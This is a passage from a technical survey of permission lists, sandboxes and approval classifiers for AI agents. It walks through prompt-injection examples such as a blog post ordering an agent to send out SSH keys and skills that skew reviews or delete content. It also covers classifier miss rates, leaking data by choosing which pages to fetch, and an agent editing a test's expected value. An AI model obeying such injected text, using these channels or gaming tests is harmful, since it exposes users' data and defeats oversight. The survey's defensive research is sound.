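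ClawGuard checks a call by extracting the tool's name and any file paths and network addresses. If any of these matches a forbidden entry, ClawGuard blocks the call, even if an allowed entry matches too. If they all match allowed entries, the call runs. Otherwise, the agent waits for the user to decide, and ClawGuard blocks the call if the user doesn't answer in time.

In the example, the third blog post contains instructions to send the user's private login key to another site. The model obeys and requests a shell command to do so. ClawGuard blocks the command because the list forbids shell commands and, independently, because the key is in `~/.ssh/`. The agent then saves its summary as planned. The post could not influence the rules because the model had written them before reading it. An attacker who controls a tool's description has a better chance of influencing them, since a model may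 read the description before it calls any tool.

Like a derivation, the list exists before the work starts and a person can read it, but it is looser. The file rules don't separate reading from writing, so the agent could overwrite old reports in `~/reports/`, whereas a Nix builder can only create a new item. An entry can also cover more than it appears to. In the example, ClawGuard lets the agent fetch two more pages from the same site under the entry for the first page.

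ClawGuard also checks the text of a tool call, not the files a program opens while running. If the list allows a project's test command, the tests can read any file the operating system lets them read. A coding agent would therefore need an ordinary sandbox underneath.

### Blocked attacks and lost work

Zhao and colleagues tested ClawGuard with five models and measured both kinds of error, at least indirectly, since a successful attack suggests excess permissions and a failed ordinary task suggests missing ones.

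Even without ClawGuard, at least 92.8% of attacks hidden in web pages and files failed, and with it nearly all did. Attacks hidden in tool descriptions or in skills (add-on files that teach an agent a procedure) succeeded more often. On three sets of these attacks, ClawGuard raised the average share that failed from 56.7% to 86.7%, from 62.1% to 89.5% and from 75.9% to 94.2%.

The next table shows how much work agents could still complete with ClawGuard, as a share of what they completed without it. In one setting, ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval. In the other, it allowed up to three approvals per task, and a task that needed more counted as failed.

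| Tasks | No approvals | Up to three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system tasks | 88.8% | 94.9% |
| Web tasks | 78.5% | 91.7% |
| Code repairs | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| **Average** | **87.4%** | **95.1%** |

The agents lost surprisingly little of the code repair work, even though a repair's inputs are hard to list beforehand. This is probably because each repair concerned a single project, so a few broad entries for its folder and tools covered most of the work. Web tasks lead to more varied pages, and without approvals the agents lost over a fifth of that work.

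The attack figures come from tests in which ClawGuard refused every request for approval, so they correspond to the 87.4%, not the 95.1%. A user who approves three requests per task might sometimes approve an attacker's request.

Six attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4. The same six worked against the other models except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted every attack in that set. They needed no extra permissions. In one, a skill for reviewing websites included an instruction to skip the review of any environmentally friendly site and give it a high score. In another, a skill for editing documents included an instruction to delete paragraphs that mention words such as "climate". The user had asked for a review or an edit, so every tool call matched the permission list.

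The quality of the list also depends on the model that writes it. Without approvals, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its completed work and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%. Zhao and colleagues think that stronger models write more precise rules. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites AuthBench, a test in which leading models had to infer a task's permissions before it began. Even these models left out access that the task needed and granted sensitive access that it did not need.

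### Rules about arguments, and rules that change

A list of allowed tools is often too coarse. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While checking the transaction history, the agent finds a note from Eve, an attacker posing as Alice, that orders a $1,500 payment to Eve. The agent needs the payment tool to pay Bob, so a rule that allows the tool also lets the agent pay Eve.

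*Progent* (2025) presents a system whose rules can also set conditions on a call's arguments. A rule for Alice's request could allow the payment tool only if the recipient is Bob and the amount is at most $1,500. The rules use JSON Schema, a standard for specifying which values structured data may contain. Language models produce this format easily, and many agents already make their tool calls in JSON. A rule can also specify what happens when Progent blocks a call. Developers can build the check into an agent, or users can route the agent's traffic through a separate program that applies it.

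A model can write Progent's rules from the user's request and revise them as the work proceeds. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes two prompts for the revision, one to decide whether the rules should change and one to change them. It warns that both prompts may contain tool results, so an attacker's text could cause the model to loosen the rules.

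Progent checks whether an update to the rules widens the agent's access, meaning that the new rules allow some call that the old rules did not. It looks for such a call with a solver, a program that can work out whether any value satisfies a set of logical conditions. By default, an update that widens access takes effect only after confirmation, while the model can tighten the rules without confirmation. This makes sense because an attacker who tricks the model into tightening the rules can stop the work but gains no access.

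According to Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. These figures measure only protection against attacks. Ma and colleagues also class Progent among the systems that preserve useful work, but they give no figure for how much it preserves.

They object that a model may write different rules for nearly identical requests. In MetaPermit, people write the rules once. For each proposed call, a model answers five set questions, such as whether the user's request justifies the call's arguments, and the rules turn the answers into a decision. The rules block the payment to Eve because Alice's request doesn't mention her. These decisions were 31% more consistent than when a model approved or refused calls directly. No malicious call ran in the tests, and agents completed more tasks than with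 two earlier defences, CaMeL and IPIGuard. But the model answers some of the questions after reading tool results, so MetaPermit loses the protection of settling permissions before any untrusted text arrives.

Software can also hide a tool from the model until the task needs it. An agent that only has to summarise an email has no use for tools that send or delete messages. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) reveal a risky tool only once it is a necessary next step and a trusted source has authorised it, for example by confirming the recipient. They count risky tools that are visible without authorisation and tasks that fail because a needed tool stayed hidden. In their own benchmark, no risky tools were visible without authorisation, and agents still completed the tasks that needed them. The protection failed when injected text could forge the authorisation.

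### Predicting the permissions for office tasks

Unlike these experiments, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* directly compares generated permission lists with the permissions each task needs, using 600 office tasks. Its author, Halil Burak Noyan, argues that companies have given employees permissions by role because working them out for every task would take too long. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a program could work out the permissions in milliseconds.

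The tasks come from an invented company with six departments. Each task is labeled with the permissions it needs, out of 15 such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 tasks to predict the permissions from the text, and tested it on the other 100.

Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 for its risk, and the weights add up to 31. The next table shows how much of that total each method removed on average, and how many tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

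| Permissions granted | Weighted access removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Those the department may use | 27.9% | 2% |
| Those the model predicts | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only those that pass both tests | 84.4% | 23% |
| The same, minus forbidden combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The 84.4% also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. On average, the model granted only 0.53 points of unnecessary access per task, so the tasks must have needed at least 4.36 of the 31 points. Even a perfect list could therefore have removed no more than about 86%.

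Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and average precision, the share of granted permissions that a task needed, had to be at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, came close to meeting the first. At the same settings, it left out a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 21% and 23% for RoBERTa-large.

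These tasks were probably easier to predict than most real work. A language model had generated them from a single policy document, and the training and test tasks came from the same six departments. Noyan acknowledges that the trained model may have memorised each department's habits. Experts who labelled tasks independently agreed almost completely with the original labels, so a task's text usually contained enough information to determine its permissions. The tasks weren't trivial, however, since a simpler method based on word frequencies missed a needed permission in 43% of them.

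The permissions were also very broad. For the failing invoice test in the online shop, even a perfect prediction from a list like Noyan's might be "read files" and "make web requests". That prediction could be ready before the agent started, but it would allow access to every file and website. Machine-readable tasks therefore make it feasible to choose among a few broad permissions, with a considerable error rate, but not to find inputs that the text doesn't mention.

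Noyan also thinks the permissions are too coarse. A quarter of the cases in which the model granted too much involved permission to read the database, and Noyan proposes splitting that permission by how sensitive the data is. A finer list would match what each task needs more closely, but the model would have more distinctions to get right.

Rules that forbid combinations of permissions can block useful work if they apply too early. One rule removes web access if the agent can also read uploaded files, because an agent with both permissions could leak the files. The rule had no effect when the model had already narrowed the permissions. Without the model, it blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks. All 28 needed web access and none needed an uploaded file, but every department had permission to read uploaded files by default. Noyan suggests enforcing such rules only when an agent tries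 to use both permissions.

No agent carried out any of the 600 tasks, so it is unclear how many of the 23% would have failed. An agent can sometimes finish a task without a permission. None of the tasks contained an attack, but Noyan warns that if an attacker can alter a task's description, the model will grant whatever permissions the altered text appears to need.

### Removing one permission at a time

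Unnecessary permissions cause no errors, so *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for them by removing permissions. It applies this method to project instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which can carry an attacker's instructions.

In their example, a developer wants the function `calculateTotal` renamed to `calculate_total`. The instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer first. Aletheia tests the file as follows:

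1. A model translates the instruction into separate permissions: to read the archive, to run the upload program and to connect to the other computer.
2. An agent does the task in a sandbox that grants all three, along with the basic permissions for editing the project.
3. Aletheia restores the project and has the agent repeat the task without one of the permissions. It does this once for each permission and never changes the instruction file.
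4. The same tests check the renamed function after every run.

Let A be the access in the full run and A₋ₚ the access after Aletheia removes permission p. Aletheia labels p unnecessary if both runs pass the tests and

A₋ₚ ⊊ A,

which means that the second run really had less access. This condition matters because permissions overlap. If the agent may read the whole folder, removing permission to read one archive inside it changes nothing. With n permissions, the procedure takes n + 1 runs.

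Shi and colleagues found that Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious instruction files and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. These results are excellent, but every run used the same small renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs hardly any access, so a request for almost anything else stands out. The few false alarms suggest that most of the harmless files required little beyond the basic permissions. An attack that needed only those permissions, such as one that added a flaw to the edited code, would be much harder to detect this way.

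If an agent passes a task's tests without a permission, it didn't need that permission for the task as the tests define it. The tests may miss part of the work, though, and another task may still need the permission. For example, an agent doesn't need to download packages to rename a function, but it does to add a library.

Repetition helps only slowly. Suppose that 5% of a project's tasks need a certain permission. If someone removes it and tries m tasks chosen at random, the chance that all of them succeed is at most

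0.95ᵐ.

That is 95% for one task and still about 36% for 20. It takes 59 successful tasks to bring it below 5%.

The results for individual permissions also can't be combined. Shi and colleagues give the example of two editing tools that can both rename the function. The agent succeeds when either one is removed, so Aletheia classifies each as unnecessary, but the agent may fail when both are removed. A failed run doesn't prove that a permission is necessary, because the agent may have chosen a bad plan or run out of time. The method can therefore identify entries that might be removed from a list, but somebody would have to test the shortened list as a whole.

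### Whether models choose the weaker tool

Even a carefully trimmed permission list usually leaves an agent some choice of tools. An agent looking up a meeting may have one tool that reads only the calendar and another that also opens email and files. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of tool models choose when they aren't told to prefer the weaker one. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three weaker and three more powerful tools, all of which could do the job. The weaker tools sometimes returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

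The results varied widely among the eleven models. In 64.9% of scenarios, Qwen3-8B used a more powerful tool before trying all the weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%. Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed errors. It chose a more powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The errors had nothing to do with permissions, though a person might also switch to a more powerful tool after two failures.

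General safety training didn't reliably reduce models' unnecessary use of powerful tools. One method cut the harmfulness score of a small Mistral model from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the model's unnecessary use of these tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In a small Qwen model, the same training raised unnecessary use from 50.4% to 60.7%. A prompt telling models to prefer weaker tools helped somewhat, but less as errors accumulated.

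Yang and colleagues then trained models to try the weaker tools first. This reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on general tests. However, the benchmark measures only the use of unnecessarily powerful tools. A weaker tool is enough for every task in it, so a model that refused to use a powerful tool, even for tasks elsewhere that required one, would get a perfect score.

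Tu and Tu included tasks that do require more access. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 1,500 artificial tasks involving a command line and online services. A run counted as a "safe success" only if the model finished the task, gathered the necessary evidence and used no more access than the task justified. The model tried each of 500 new tasks four or eight times. Safe successes rose from 64.36% to 98.48% of runs, while runs that succeeded but used excess access fell from 4.56% to 0.79%.

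Most of that improvement came from the model finishing the task more often. The two categories together show that it finished in about 69% of runs before training and 99% afterwards. That increase accounts for about 30 of the 34 percentage points gained, and greater restraint accounts for the other four. These figures come from the best of three training attempts. The other two reached about 86% in a smaller comparison.

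The restraint didn't carry over well to unfamiliar tasks. On Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the trained model chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in 45.0% of scenarios, compared with 45.2% before training. Tu and Tu then trained it on 400 more tasks, half of them similar in style to that benchmark, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding a prompt that asked for restraint lowered it to 26.7%. The model completed slightly more of the benchmark's tasks after the extra training, so the lower rate didn't come from giving up on tasks. Tu and Tu still recommend keeping permission checks and a sandbox around a trained model.

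## Granting more access while the agent works

A permission list written before work starts can't include inputs that the agent discovers along the way, such as the online issue in the shop example. The agent can instead start with a short list and ask for more. When the sandbox refuses an action, the agent states what it needs and why, and a person or another program decides whether to allow it.

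### A request in Zed

Zed turned on its agent's sandbox by default in release 1.14. Suppose the shop's agent runs in Zed and the online issue is on GitHub. The request would then go roughly like this:

1. The agent tries to fetch the page. Nobody has allowed `github.com`, so the sandbox refuses.
2. The agent requests access to `github.com` and gives a reason, for example that a comment in the library's code refers to an issue there.
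3. Zed shows the user the requested access and the reason.
4. The user refuses, or grants access for this one action, for the rest of the conversation, or always.
5. If the user agrees, Zed runs the action with the extra access.

According to Zed's documentation, an agent can also ask to access every website, write to a particular folder or almost anywhere, or run a command without the sandbox. A sandboxed command can never get permission to change Git's records. The documentation advises users to grant the narrowest access that lets the task proceed, and to approve unfamiliar commands only once.

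The model's stated reason is useful if the user can check it. In the shop, the user could open the library's code and look for the comment, but that takes much longer than clicking a button. The model may also have just read an attacker's text, so a plausible reason doesn't show that the request is safe.

### How lasting grants become excess permission

Zed saves an "always" grant in its settings, so it also applies to later conversations. A user who always allows GitHub to get one rounding error fixed also allows it for tasks unrelated to the shop. By contrast, adding X11 to icat's list of inputs gave only icat's build access to X11.

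Let A₀ be the access an agent has before anyone grants more, and let Gᵢ be the lasting grants made during task i. Task t then starts with

A₀ ∪ G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₜ₋₁.

This set never shrinks unless someone deletes a grant. If each of 100 tasks adds one address that no other task needs, the next task starts with 100 excess permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how choosing "always allow" reduces interruptions but silently widens what the user trusts.

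Many Claude Code users have granted very broad access. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that allows shell commands. 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can start any other program. Those two shares may refer to all users or only to users with rules, so the share of all users with such broad rules could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

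Revoking access can be difficult. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These generally did better, but Claude Cowork offered no way to revoke access to a folder. New sessions didn't inherit the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

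### Choosing an input or answering a request

Android went through a similar change. Early versions listed an app's permissions at installation, and the user had to accept them all or do without the app. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have had to ask for sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera, while they run. The user can refuse one permission and keep using the app. The timing also helps people judge a request, since a request for the camera makes sense just after the user has pressed a button to scan a code.

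A powerbox grants access without a separate permission request. When a sandboxed app on macOS needs a document, the operating system shows the file picker, and the app gets access to the file the user chooses. As with Hardy's capabilities, one act both names the file and grants access to it, and the app can't suggest a different file.

People can point an agent to some of its inputs in this way, for example by attaching a report to summarise, pasting the address of a web page, or selecting a workspace folder in Anthropic's Cowork. In the shop, the programmer could point to the failing test and the project folder, but not to the online issue, because the programmer doesn't know it exists.

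The agent has to suggest an input like that, and the user can only accept or refuse it. This removes much of the powerbox's protection, because an attacker who influences the agent can also influence what it suggests.

### How carefully people review requests

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic thinks many people approve by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

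The approval rate alone doesn't prove this. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of them. The figure for plans is hard to compare because people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. In Claude Code, for example, users refuse a plan by continuing to plan and telling Claude what to change.

Other evidence does suggest that people review requests poorly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research that found people may not understand a request even when they see it, and that they pay less attention to repeated warnings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. The most common problem, in 80 reports, was automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. For example, a request to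 run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything its author wanted.

Software could learn from a user's past permission choices and stop asking. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* describes a model that predicted people's choices with 85.1% accuracy, or 94.4% when the model was confident. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A model trained on such answers could accurately predict that a tired user will click "allow", but that prediction would be a poor reason to grant access.

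### Testing people with a dangerous command

Anthropic tested human review by showing people a permission request they should have refused. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester chose.

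The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic reviewer, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a person had approved. The testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By these figures, 110 commands would have got past both. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

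Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects, and a classifier may find it easier to recognise an obviously dangerous command than one whose danger depends on the project. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the classifier would have refused harmless ones. Even with these limitations, 13.6% isn't a reassuring result for human review, especially since the testers knew they were being evaluated.

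People did better in an independent study that used fewer and clearer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language, and seven of them went beyond its instructions. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

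A second group was asked to approve only the ten actions a model had flagged. These included all seven excessive actions, but people approved 46% of those. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, people might have welcomed a call to the airport to confirm a flight even though they hadn't asked for one.

A third group first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and for 114 of the 140 rules they chose "ask", which postponed the decision. This group blocked only 40% of the excessive actions, the lowest share of the three groups. People had approved most of the excessive actions that got through.

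### What auto mode reviews

Auto mode gives the decision to a second model, the classifier. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code handles an action:

1. It applies the user's rules for allowing, asking about or forbidding actions. It sets aside rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as a rule that allows any Python command.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits in the working folder, with exceptions for certain protected files and for reading outside that folder.
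3. It sends most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and can look for a safer approach or ask the user.

After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instructions for Claude and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and the contents so that an attacker's text in them couldn't reach the classifier directly. Without this information, the classifier may not be able to tell whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it wants to cancel. Zed's prompt, by contrast, shows the agent's reason to the person who decides.

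The classifier assesses how dangerous an action is and whether the user authorised it. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in Git), and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

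### The classifier's errors

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that is biased towards blocking. If the result is to block, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. Anthropic published the following error rates in March 2026. An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised.

| | Quick check alone | Full review |
|---|---|---|
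| Ordinary actions blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full review blocks far less ordinary work but misses more dangerous actions. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully check every action.

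Error rates can be much higher when requests are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 requests that deliberately left the target, scope or risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, including edits in the project folder, which it allows without review. Among the 160 actions that the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked and blocked 31.9% of those it should have allowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's results to the different kind of work.

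### Changes since early 2026

The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. It also gets more context. For example, before a command that could discard work, Claude Code tells it whether the project has unsaved changes in Git. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, to attack the classifier, and then strengthened it. Across the attacks Anthropic had seen and a separate set it hadn't, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were artificial, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17% for overeager actions.

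Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could account for part of the gap.

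In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. Simon Willison (2026) wants more independent confirmation before treating the problem as solved.

The most useful change for unforeseen needs may be how auto mode grants network access. Claude now lists the websites a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews the list and the command together. If the classifier approves, Claude Code opens those sites for that command only. The shop's agent could reach the online issue this way without leaving GitHub open for the next task. People tend to grant lasting access because they dislike repeated questions, but a program can review every request.

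### Running the command before deciding

People and classifiers often have to decide whether to approve a command based on its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, whose effect depends on the project's Makefile. It normally deletes files that the build can recreate, but in another project it could delete the source code.

The Caper system saves a snapshot of the sandbox, turns off the network and runs the command. A separate model then compares a short report of the command's effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the command's output to the agent. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. Nix also collects results only after a build step ends, but it doesn't compare them with a request.

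Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed something, each paired with a harmless version that used the same command. When the reviewing model had no report of the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the report, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. The review took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

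With Claude Code's auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in the Caper evaluation ended in harm. That test used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figure doesn't describe the product Anthropic ships. None of the tasks included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

Caper is less helpful when the agent asks for network access, because restoring a snapshot can't bring back data that has already left the computer. Someone would still need to decide whether the shop's agent could contact GitHub.

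### A ceiling on what anyone can grant

A request lets the agent get an input that nobody foresaw, but its safety then depends on a decision that is sometimes wrong. If a reviewer misses each dangerous request with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k requests gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ᵏ.

Auto mode missed 11% of dangerous requests in the tester study. At that rate, if errors were independent, at least one of ten dangerous requests would get through about 69% of the time. At the testers' own miss rate, at least one would almost certainly get through. But errors are probably not independent, since a reviewer that misjudges one request is likely to misjudge a similar one.

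A fixed ceiling can limit the damage from these errors. Let M be all the access that anyone may grant during the task. The agent's access A at any moment then satisfies

A₀ ⊆ A ⊆ M.

A wrong decision can expose anything in M but nothing outside it. Zed keeps Git's records out of reach of sandboxed commands, but an agent can ask to run a command without the sandbox, so the actual limit includes everything the user's account can do. Claude Code's rules against particular actions apply in every mode, and an administrator can set them for a whole company. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a replacement for it.

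Setting the ceiling takes much less foresight than listing every input. The shop's programmer only has to predict that a repair may require public web pages and won't require the live customer database, without predicting the specific online issue. The programmer can let the classifier decide on the web pages, and can keep the database password off the machine.

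## Controlling what leaves the sandbox when reading stays open

The shop's programmer can keep the database password off the machine because the repair doesn't need it. The shop's source code may be just as private, but the agent can't fix the invoice without reading it. Once the agent has read the code, a sandbox can protect it only by controlling where it goes.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty on shared computers. A customer gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that somebody else owns. The service may do the job badly, or it may leak the data to its owner. Lampson points out that wrong results reveal a bad job, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it can't leak the data.

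The service could write the data to a file that the service's owner can open, or encode it in the amount it charges, because the owner gets a copy of the bill. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel, since it is supposed to carry information. The service could also vary how hard it works, so that another program on the same computer could read the data from changes in speed. This is a covert channel, because nobody intended the computer's speed to carry information.

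A rule against calling any other program would stop these leaks, but Lampson rejects it as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system are calls. Lampson instead lets a confined program call only programs that are trusted or confined themselves. An agent usually calls a model on another company's computers at every step, so its user has to trust that company with everything the agent reads. The user can't confine the other websites and online tools the agent contacts, and has little reason to trust most of them.

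Lampson proposes that the customer should determine what goes into legitimate channels, for example by calculating the bill from published prices. Where full control is impractical, the customer can at least limit how much information a channel carries.

### Accepting files after the agent stops

An agent's edits are easier to control than its messages because they stay on the disk until something else uses them. Nix collects a builder's output only after the builder exits. A coding agent can work similarly if it edits a copy of the project and somebody accepts the result.

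Git can create such a copy, called a worktree. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes worktrees as the usual way for coding agents to keep their files separate. It objects that a worktree duplicates every file, even those the agent never changes, and that Git handles text much better than large binary files.

A copy-on-write layer avoids this duplication by copying a file only when the agent first changes it. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, present one called BranchFS. In the shop it would work like this:

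1. BranchFS freezes the project and creates an empty branch on top of it. The agent can still read every file.
2. When the agent edits `config/billing.toml`, BranchFS copies the file into the branch and changes only the copy. If the agent deletes a file, BranchFS records the deletion in the branch and keeps the original.
3. The harness runs the tests on the branch.
4. If the tests pass, BranchFS applies the changes and deletions to the project. Otherwise, it discards the branch.

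BranchFS creates a branch in under 350 microseconds, however large the project is. It also captures changes made by shell commands, such as package installations, which Claude Code's per-file snapshots miss. Several agents can try different repairs at the same time. BranchFS applies the first successful branch and invalidates the others because they started from a version that is now out of date.

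An accepted branch overwrites existing files, while a Nix builder can only add a new item to the store, so the check before acceptance matters more for a branch. If passing the tests is enough for acceptance, an agent could still succeed by raising a test's expected invoice total by one cent. The programmer could catch this by running the original tests instead of the branch's copy. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that can also keep the changes without applying or deleting them, so a person could read them first.

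As with Caper's snapshots, discarding a branch can't undo what has already left the computer, such as an email, a payment or an uploaded file. If such actions must wait for approval, the agent can prepare a draft and let a program outside the sandbox send it.

An accepted file, such as the malicious Makefile in Zed's example, can also do harm later because the developer's tools run it with wider permissions than the agent had. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes ZTAC, a system that checks which file a name actually leads to before allowing access, and applies the same limits to every program the agent starts. In the paper's own tests, ZTAC contained 72 of 74 attacks but broke 3 of 7 ordinary workflows, including one that saved changes with Git.

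Nix partly avoids this problem because any later build step that uses an output runs in its own sandbox. A programmer could likewise accept the changes and then run the repaired shop's tests and builds in a sandbox. But the live shop needs access to real customers and payments, so the code has to be trustworthy before it is deployed.

### What an allowed address permits

Network access is usually controlled by an allowlist that a proxy enforces from outside the sandbox. Anthropic now describes an allowed address as a "capability grant", because the agent can use every function available there. It adopted this view after learning that hidden instructions could make Cowork send out a user's files through an address the product needed. Similarly, a programmer who allows a code-hosting site so that an agent can read an issue may also let it post comments and upload files.

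Sandlock can restrict requests by type and by part of a site, as well as by address. It could limit the shop's agent to fetching pages from the library's issue list. On encrypted sites, which now include almost all websites, this requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic, and programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate. Without decryption, Sandlock can check only the destination. Anthropic warns that the default proxy in its sandbox software relies on the site name a program supplies, so code can sometimes use an allowed name to reach a different site.

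Even a request that only fetches a page can carry information, because the agent chooses which page to fetch. If it may fetch any of n pages, k requests can carry up to

k × log₂ n bits.

An agent that can fetch any of 10,000 permitted pages can leak about 13.3 bits per request to anyone who can see which pages it fetches, so ten requests are enough to leak a 128-bit key. Allowing fewer pages or fewer requests reduces how much the agent can leak, as Lampson suggested for covert channels.

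A proxy can also keep login keys away from the agent. The agent sends a request without a key, and the proxy checks the address, adds the key and forwards the request. An attacker who hijacks the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still use the key's access while the agent is running, unless the proxy also restricts the requests. If the key can delete a repository, a proxy that checks only the address is another confused deputy, because it will add the key to the attacker's delete request and forward it.

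Another approach is to split a task into stages. Wang and Zheng cite what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate with the outside. Sandlock can run each stage with its own limits, so that no stage combines all three. For example, one stage could read the shop's code without network access, while another fetches web pages without access to the code.

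The stages still have to exchange some information. In the shop, the agent finds the issue's address while offline and has to pass it to the online stage. A hijacked agent could put private data in that address, so something outside the agent has to check it.

### CaMeL on one task

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" (2025), tracks where each piece of data came from. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary code that runs a program line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of the kind of program CaMeL runs. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at 3 pm:

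1. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request but not the chat. It writes a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address and sends the message.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and fetches the chat. It labels the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. The second model reads the chat and extracts an email address. It can't use any tools, and the planner never sees its answer. The interpreter stores the address along with its labels.
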